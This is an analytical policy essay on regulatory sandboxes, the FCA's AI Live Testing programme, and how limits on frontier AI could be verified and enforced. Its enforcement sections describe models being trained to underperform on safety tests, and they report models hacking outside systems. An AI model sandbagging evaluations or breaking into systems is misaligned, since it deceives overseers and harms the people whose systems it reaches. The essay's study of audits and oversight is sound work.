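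Not all firms accepted into the sandbox test their product. In the second cohort, 31 firms met the criteria but only 24 were ready to test. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, the regulator's review of its innovation services, reports that only 44% of accepted firms in wholesale finance tested their product. Among firms that wanted to issue shares in investment funds as digital tokens, 25% tested.

The same review reports that eight in ten firms found the FCA's innovation services useful. The FCA's more recent *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) suggests that about 71% of past sandbox participants were still active in September 2026. This preliminary figure combines firms that entered ten years ago with recent entrants and has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the sandbox helped firms survive. The FCA is still investigating how many of the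 original products remain in use.

### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

The FCA chooses firms with promising ideas, so firms that enter its sandbox might have attracted investors anyway. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) therefore compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later, since both groups eventually passed the FCA's selection.

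Suppose one firm enters the sandbox in 2016 and another in 2018. If the first firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter rises from 6% to 10% after it enters, while the second firm's rises from 6% to 7% over the same months, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The comparison removes lasting differences between the firms and any change in the market that affected both.

The researchers applied this method to 56 firms from the first five cohorts, using data from 2014 to mid-2019. Entering the sandbox increased a firm's chance of obtaining capital in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. If quarters were independent, an increase from 6.1% to 9.2% would increase the chance of obtaining capital at least once in two years from about 40% to 54%. Entry also increased the amount raised by about 15%, or $700,000 for an average deal.

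The 15% is harder to interpret than the change in the chance of raising money. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. The resulting percentage depends partly on whether they counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. They found an effect of similar size with a method that uses the amounts directly.

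The method also depends on entry dates being unrelated to firms' prospects. A firm might apply just as its product is ready for the market, when it would have looked for investors anyway, or delay raising money until the FCA accepts it. Cornelli and colleagues found no unusual rise in fundraising during the year before entry, and entry dates had little relation to the firms' age or other visible characteristics. The result was almost the same when they compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered. These checks make the finding more credible, but they can't rule out that firms became ready for customers and investors at the same time.

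Cornelli and colleagues also found that 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of similar firms outside the sandbox. This finding is weaker evidence than the funding result because it doesn't compare early entrants with later ones. The FCA may have chosen firms that were more likely to survive.

### A second study of the same firms

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) reached a different conclusion about the same five cohorts in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. They matched each sandbox company with one of the same age in the same industry. The sandbox companies averaged about 22 employees, compared with 11 at the others, and raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13%. But the researchers found no significant improvement after entry, even when they compared only companies that entered at different times, as Cornelli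 and colleagues had done. They concluded that the sandbox mainly selected stronger companies.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Hellmann and colleagues' main comparison, of 38 sandbox companies with 38 others, the estimated chance of raising money in a quarter fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry, but the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range, but a 50% relative increase would not be, because the companies in Hellmann and colleagues' comparison raised money more often to begin with. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because they adjust differently for a firm's age and location.

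Neither study could compare accepted firms with rejected ones, because the FCA does not publish the names of those it turns down. With ten times as many applicants as places, the regulator could produce better evidence by drawing lots among equally suitable firms and tracking both those it accepts and those it rejects.

The Oxford study also found that more high-growth start-ups formed in a company's industry two to three quarters after it entered the sandbox, and that more of the industry's other start-ups raised money after a year. One possible reason is that rivals can copy a solution the regulator has already accepted. For example, the first regulated platform for selling shares in start-ups to the public agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same approach.

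This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The researchers tested nine quarters for each of two outcomes, so about two of the 18 results would have met the loosest standard of significance by chance. A boom in one industry could also produce both sandbox applicants and new start-ups. If the effect is real, it matters more to the public than one firm's funding, because new competitors can lower prices and improve services.

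### Customers and changes to the rules

Funding, survival and the number of new firms measure business success, but a lender might attract investors and survive for years by overcharging its customers. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to assess sandboxes' effect on consumers, and that systematic data on the firms' customers and revenue did not exist.

A good outcome can register as a failure on these measures. If a trial revealed that an automated adviser was steering people into unsuitable investments, and its maker closed down as a result, the sandbox would have protected the public, but the closure would lower the average for sandbox participants in both studies. To judge whether trials protect people, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and compensation between customers of sandbox firms and customers of similar firms outside the sandbox.

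There is somewhat more evidence that trials inform the rules. The FCA recently brought together firms that plan to issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, to test how proposed requirements would work in practice. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* describes how Amplifi, a company that uses AI to make financial documents clearer, tested its product in the sandbox and contributed to an FCA consultation and consumer research. It is harder to find a specific rule that the FCA changed because of a trial's results. If the FCA published a short list of the rules it would keep, change or drop after each trial, outsiders could check whether it followed through.

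### Picking winners, riskwashing and staff time

Critics say a sandbox lets officials pick winners. The FCA denies doing this, and its criteria do not include a firm's size or profits. Rejected firms can still apply for ordinary authorisation, and the FCA did not tighten the rules for them when it opened the sandbox. But the FCA must judge which ideas are new and useful, and both studies suggest that investors favour the firms it chooses. The possible benefits to other start-ups reduce this concern, provided competitors can learn what the regulator accepted.

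Another criticism is that approval works as advertising. Critics use the term *riskwashing* when a risky product is made to seem safer by associating it with a regulator. FF News reported that some participants in a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte described acceptance as a "badge of honour", and that users of the scheme thought it made them more credible to customers and investors.

The timing of the extra funding fits this account. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms were already raising more in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished, so investors seem to have responded partly to acceptance itself. Investors may reasonably treat acceptance as information, because the FCA examines applicants. The effect was also larger for young firms, about which investors knew least. The effect was about half as large for firms whose chief executive had a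 background in financial law, which suggests that the regulator's advice had some value too.

Customers are in a weaker position than investors, who can ask for a firm's accounts and test plan. A customer may take acceptance into the sandbox to mean that the product is safe, when it means only that the FCA thought it worth testing. The FCA names participants on its website only once they begin testing, which makes it harder for a firm to advertise a trial that never happens. It could also require firms to tell customers that the product is on trial and that acceptance is not an endorsement.

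The hardest criticism to assess is that sandboxes take too much staff time. The FCA has accepted only about 200 firms in ten years, and each now gets a case officer for authorisation from the start, according to FF News' *Support for Innovative Products and New Firms*. Staff also assessed 142 applications last year to select 14 participants. The FCA has less labour-intensive ways to help, including an advice service that had accepted 735 applications by the end of 2023. Advice is enough for a firm that only needs to know which rules apply. A live trial is worth the extra work if it answers a question that advice cannot, such as whether customers understand a warning, and if the regulator shares the answer with firms that did not take part.

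### AI Live Testing

In 2025 the FCA started a separate programme, AI Live Testing, for financial firms that want to use AI. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026), it is for products that already work in a pilot and are close to market. Many of its participants are established companies that the FCA already regulates, whereas about 70% of applications to the original sandbox come from firms no more than two years old, many of which still need authorisation.

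The first group in the FCA's live AI testing programme began in October 2025 and included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* lists tools that help people deal with debt, get financial advice and make spending decisions. A second group of eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-reporting company Experian, started testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Their products include AI agents that make payments and systems that look for money laundering.

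Firms also receive different help. In the original sandbox, a case officer spends much of the time helping a firm towards authorisation. In AI Live Testing, FCA staff and a technical partner, the London company Advai, help firms work out how to evaluate an AI system, who should be accountable for it and how to monitor it in use. This support is closer to what a regulator would need for staged deployment.

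On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a guide to good and poor practice that draws on the live tests, ordinary supervision and discussions with industry. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the guide has three main subjects: the treatment of consumers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and firms' ability to keep operating when systems fail. The guide explains how existing rules apply to AI, since the FCA has long said it will not write separate AI rules.

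The FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and lawyers expect it to respond with tougher supervision and enforcement, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. The two test groups contain only 14 different companies, so the FCA must have found nearly all of those failings in other ways. A voluntary trial is also a poor way to find the most careless firms, because it attracts those that are willing to let the regulator watch.

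The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027. Large banks in the programme could provide the evidence about effects on customers that is missing for the original sandbox. For example, a bank could offer an AI debt adviser to a randomly chosen group of customers, keep its existing service for the rest, and compare complaints, missed payments and debts a year later. The second group of firms is due to finish testing by the end of 2026, after about nine months, so some of these effects may appear only after the evaluation is published.

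## Enforcement, competition and the cost of delay

Voluntary sandboxes attract firms that are willing to let a regulator watch, but a limit on frontier AI also has to hold for companies that would rather exceed it. Outsiders must therefore be able to detect violations, and the penalty must exceed what a company gains by going too fast.

### What an outsider needs to see

The records that an outsider needs depend on the kind of limit.

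| Limit | What the outsider must see | How a company could mislead | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Which chips ran which jobs | Label research as customer service | Inspect random jobs, and compare the total with electricity use |
| Waiting period | When the weights last changed, and who has used the model | Use an unregistered copy | Match the weights to a filed hash, and interview staff |
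| Safety gate | Test results and how the company ran the tests | Train the model to underperform | Repeat the tests after retraining the model |
| Risk limit | All of the above, plus incidents and safeguards | Choose favourable assumptions | Compare several assessors' estimates |

Compute is the easiest of these to check by sampling. Suppose a company is allowed to use 15% of its chip-hours for research but uses 20%, and labels the extra 5% as customer service. An auditor who can recognise research and inspects 60 chip-hours at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. But a random sample cannot reveal a data centre that the company left off its list, so the auditor also needs purchase records and power bills.

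Test results are harder to verify because a model may perform below its ability. The AI Futures Project suggests training the model on AI research tasks to bring out its full ability. AI auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to do badly on tests. Engineers can shut these auditors down afterwards and wipe their memories, which would reassure a company worried about its secrets.

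Better technology might let outsiders check a limit while seeing less. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe chips that report securely on the code they run, spot checks on computation, and power meters that help infer what kind of work a data centre does. None of this technology is mature, and even by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. Fist and colleagues warn that without it, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", presumably because a partial limit is harder to check than a complete stop. The AI Futures Project is less worried about checking limits within one country, where it thinks auditors inside the companies and government enforcement should be enough.

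### Who could look

An outsider's access can range from reading published documents to working permanently inside the company. In between, a company might answer set questions or run chosen tests, as several did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR has also had employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. An embedded evaluator can follow up a surprising remark with the engineer who made it, and is more likely to notice what a report leaves out. Even requests from outside can help. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 test incident only while gathering records for METR.

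Evaluators with good access may still be unable to tell the public much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. A law could let companies keep such details from competitors but require them to show the details to the regulator.

Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch to a more generous agency. An AI company that hires its own auditor can do the same. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the good question of who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter accreditation. In September 2026 California's governor signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors,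 according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A state could go further by assigning auditors from such a registry and paying them from a levy on the industry.

Assessors with good access can still produce poor assessments. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and broaden the expertise involved, but that tests that measure what assessors want to measure are still very difficult to design.

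Government staff could do some of the work themselves. Fist and colleagues want the US testing body, CAISI, to have at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside frontier companies. They also support a federal bill to protect whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a compute cap if the penalties were harsh, since many engineers would probably know about a large violation. This check will weaken if AI agents take over more of the research and fewer people see what the company is doing.

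### Trust but verify in California

California's SB 53 relies mainly on companies' own disclosures. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, explains why. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. This avoids committing the state to detailed rules that may soon be out of date.

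So far the law does more to obtain the disclosures than to verify them. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But the state has no systematic way to discover a false statement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the law does not require independent audits or create a dedicated regulator, and that it cannot stop a release.

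Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early choices about how to apply the law will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One choice is how detailed a company's safety framework must be. The bill sets no particular standards for these frameworks, according to a California Assembly analysis. An auditor can check a promise to run named tests before any internal use, but a company can hardly break a promise to "test appropriately". Officials must also decide which companies the law covers and which incident reports to investigate first. The Carnegie report calls for more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement.

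A new California bill, the ASSURE Act, would add some of the missing verification. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on the same day as SB 27 (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). It would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). State officials could also halt a model's training in an emergency (AIAIAI.FYI, *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal).

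### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The first covers models in training and in use, and includes a promise to keep them from hacking into systems.

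The accord set no dates, but the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | First deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
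| An independent external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord also does not limit the speed of development, so a company could keep every promise and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

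Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said the companies understood they had to police themselves, and that he would never "stifle" a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He also pointed to the growth that AI investment brings. There is a reasonable case for starting with self-policing. Companies can hire auditors within months, while a law may take a year or more, and the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Congress could also see whether the audits are useful before writing them into a statute.

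The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu also cites a same-day New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, an internal safety team will achieve little unless someone with power over the executives acts on its findings.

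A company can abandon a voluntary promise when competition makes it hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its commitment to stop training at a certain threshold. If a company broke a binding limit, such as the one in SB 27, the state could seek daily fines.

### Why companies wait for each other

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell of the table is A's payoff and the second is B's.

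| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Each company therefore prefers to slow only if the other does, which game theorists call an assurance game. Both would be better off slowing together, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

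With these payoffs, A should slow if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. Slowing is harder to justify when there are more companies. If there are five, and slowing is the better choice only when everyone does it, A has to trust all four rivals. If each is 80% likely to slow, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is only 41%, so A would race even though it expects each rival to slow. Embedded evaluators could help by giving every company good evidence about the others.

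Evidence that one company has slowed won't persuade the other to slow if racing alone has a higher payoff than slowing together. Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 4 instead of 2. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and A would race even with proof that B had slowed. An expected penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing the better choice in every case. If inspectors caught only half of violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed 2.

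Amodei and others have said they would slow down if their rivals did, which fits the first table. But companies lose nothing by saying this, and the reward for racing alone may grow as a company gets closer to automating its research. The AI Futures Project hopes trusted risk assessments would let companies slow down step by step, each responding to what the others had done. It admits this would be fragile, because if one company broke away, all of them could go back to racing. A law with penalties would be safer, since it would work in either game.

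### Would China catch up?

American law does not bind Chinese developers, so a limit that removed American companies' incentive to race each other could still let China take the lead. Trump describes AI development as a contest between the two countries with no "second place". People who fear how the Chinese government would use very powerful AI can reasonably conclude that an American slowdown would make the world more dangerous, even if American companies used the time well.

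The best reply is that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

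These estimates imply a rough limit on how long the United States could delay before China caught up. If the United States stopped and China took a year to close a six-month lead, China would be advancing at about half its present speed, without new American work to learn from. If China's speed falls by half as much as America's, then slowing the United States to half speed would slow China to three quarters, and the lead would last 24 months. The United States would then be 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been, the same as if it had stopped for a year. On these assumptions, slowing down more gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay possible before China catches up.

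The risk of theft strengthens the reply, because American companies are still far from being able to protect their models against a foreign government. The first country to build a dangerous model may not have it to itself for long. Slowing research while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. But the one-year figure is a judgement by people who favour pacing, and Chinese researchers might find better algorithms on their own. IFP would try to extend the lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation.

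A delay of several years would require an agreement between the US and China. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do more "because we're leading". An agreement would also need stronger verification than a domestic law, because a government can hide a data centre more easily than a company can. If the agreement collapsed after both countries had kept building computers that they were not allowed to use for research, progress could be extremely fast.

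### What delay costs

About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 600,000 more deaths. If it could prevent half, the delay would mean 30 million more. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a 1% gain in income is worth over $1 trillion a year. As with the drug lag in medicine, nobody can name the people who die waiting, so regulators can easily ignore them.

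How much of this a limit would sacrifice depends on what it delays. A cap on research leaves existing models on sale, and hospitals and businesses are far from using everything those models can do. IFP's version of pacing would move computing power and staff from the riskiest research into new applications, which might bring some benefits sooner. A research cap would mainly delay discoveries that require a stronger model. A rule that kept finished models from the public would do more harm, because people would lose benefits that already existed.

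The remaining loss of life can still be justified if the delay makes a catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a delay that led to 600,000 deaths would save as many lives as it lost, on average, by reducing the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 13,000. For a delay that led to 30 million deaths, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 270. Someone who thinks the risk is anywhere near the 40% in the AI Futures Project's illustrative example will easily believe that a delay could achieve either reduction. But if the whole risk is only 1 in 100,000, neither delay is justified, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer lives, on average, than the delay would lose.

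The size of the risk is therefore a large part of the dispute, but supporters of delay also have to show that an extra year would reduce it. If they did not have to show this, the same arithmetic would justify another year of delay every year.

### Large companies and small ones

A 90-day wait costs an established company some sales, but it can keep selling its previous model. A start-up with one product and enough money for 12 months loses a quarter of the time it has left. Audits also burden smaller companies more. A $10 million audit costs 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. The signatories of the White House accord have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives six large companies a chance to write standards that suit them.

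Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting smaller firms. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues, and SB 27's main limits would apply only to those with large research budgets. A speed limit of this kind would help smaller competitors catch up by holding back the leaders.

The revenue exemptions create a different problem, because a developer with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. A well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it has sold anything. SB 53 partly covers this case by requiring any developer above its compute threshold to publish a basic report. A better rule would apply the same safety standard to every model with dangerous abilities but charge for the assessment according to the developer's income. A free public evaluation would remove much of a start-up's disadvantage, though the start-up would still have to stay in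 business while it waited for the result.

### A regulator with too much power

A government that can stop a company from training or releasing a model can use that power for other purposes. It might hold up a company whose chief executive had criticised the president, or approve a friendly company on weaker evidence. Such motives are easier to hide when a decision depends heavily on expert judgement. Courts might take months to intervene, and judges would find it hard to overrule an official who said a model was too dangerous to release.

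The industry could also capture the regulator. Companies would press assessors to report low risks, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. Few people have the necessary expertise, and they move between companies and regulators. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives companies' reports, and an adviser now works for OpenAI. None of these moves is improper.

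Simple rules reduce both dangers. An official can still take a bribe to ignore a breach of a compute cap, but other people can count the chips and expose the breach. Where judgement is unavoidable, the law can require several independent assessors and published reasons. An emergency power like the one in the ASSURE Act would be safer if each halt expired after a few weeks unless a court extended it. Auditors could rotate between companies so that they don't depend on any one of them.

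These safeguards would not remove the risk of abuse, but without a regulator, company executives would make the same decisions, and they also have incentives to judge badly. IFP warns that automated research could give a leading company far more capable models than anyone else has, and with them great economic or political power. Distrust of concentrated power is therefore a reason to want checks on both regulators and companies.

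### Preparing before slowing down

IFP's August 2026 report does not recommend an immediate slowdown. IFP accepts that companies are automating more of their research, but doubts that anyone knows how much this will speed up progress. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple METR forecast had AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for instance if companies ran short of data or if gains in mathematics and coding did not carry over to work that is harder to check.

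When IFP was writing, Anthropic's tests showed faster progress since the Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. METR later found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This makes IFP's doubts less persuasive, although it does not show how far the acceleration will go.

IFP proposes 23 measures that should be worth having even if the danger never arrives. They include a better-funded CAISI, research on verification, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease. The government would also set its thresholds for risky research in advance, so that it could act quickly if a company crossed one. IFP fears that politicians who had not prepared would respond to a disaster with a crude measure such as a ban on new data centres.

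The AI Futures Project agrees that preparing would help, but believes the government could start to slow frontier development now with almost no preparation. It worries that waiting for a threshold may fail, because people may not agree that AI has reached it until AI has passed more dangerous ones. Anthropic, for example, may have met its own threshold for accelerated research almost four months before it said so. A government could guard against such delays by passing a modest compute cap that takes effect on a fixed date unless officials have set the thresholds and hired people to check them by then.
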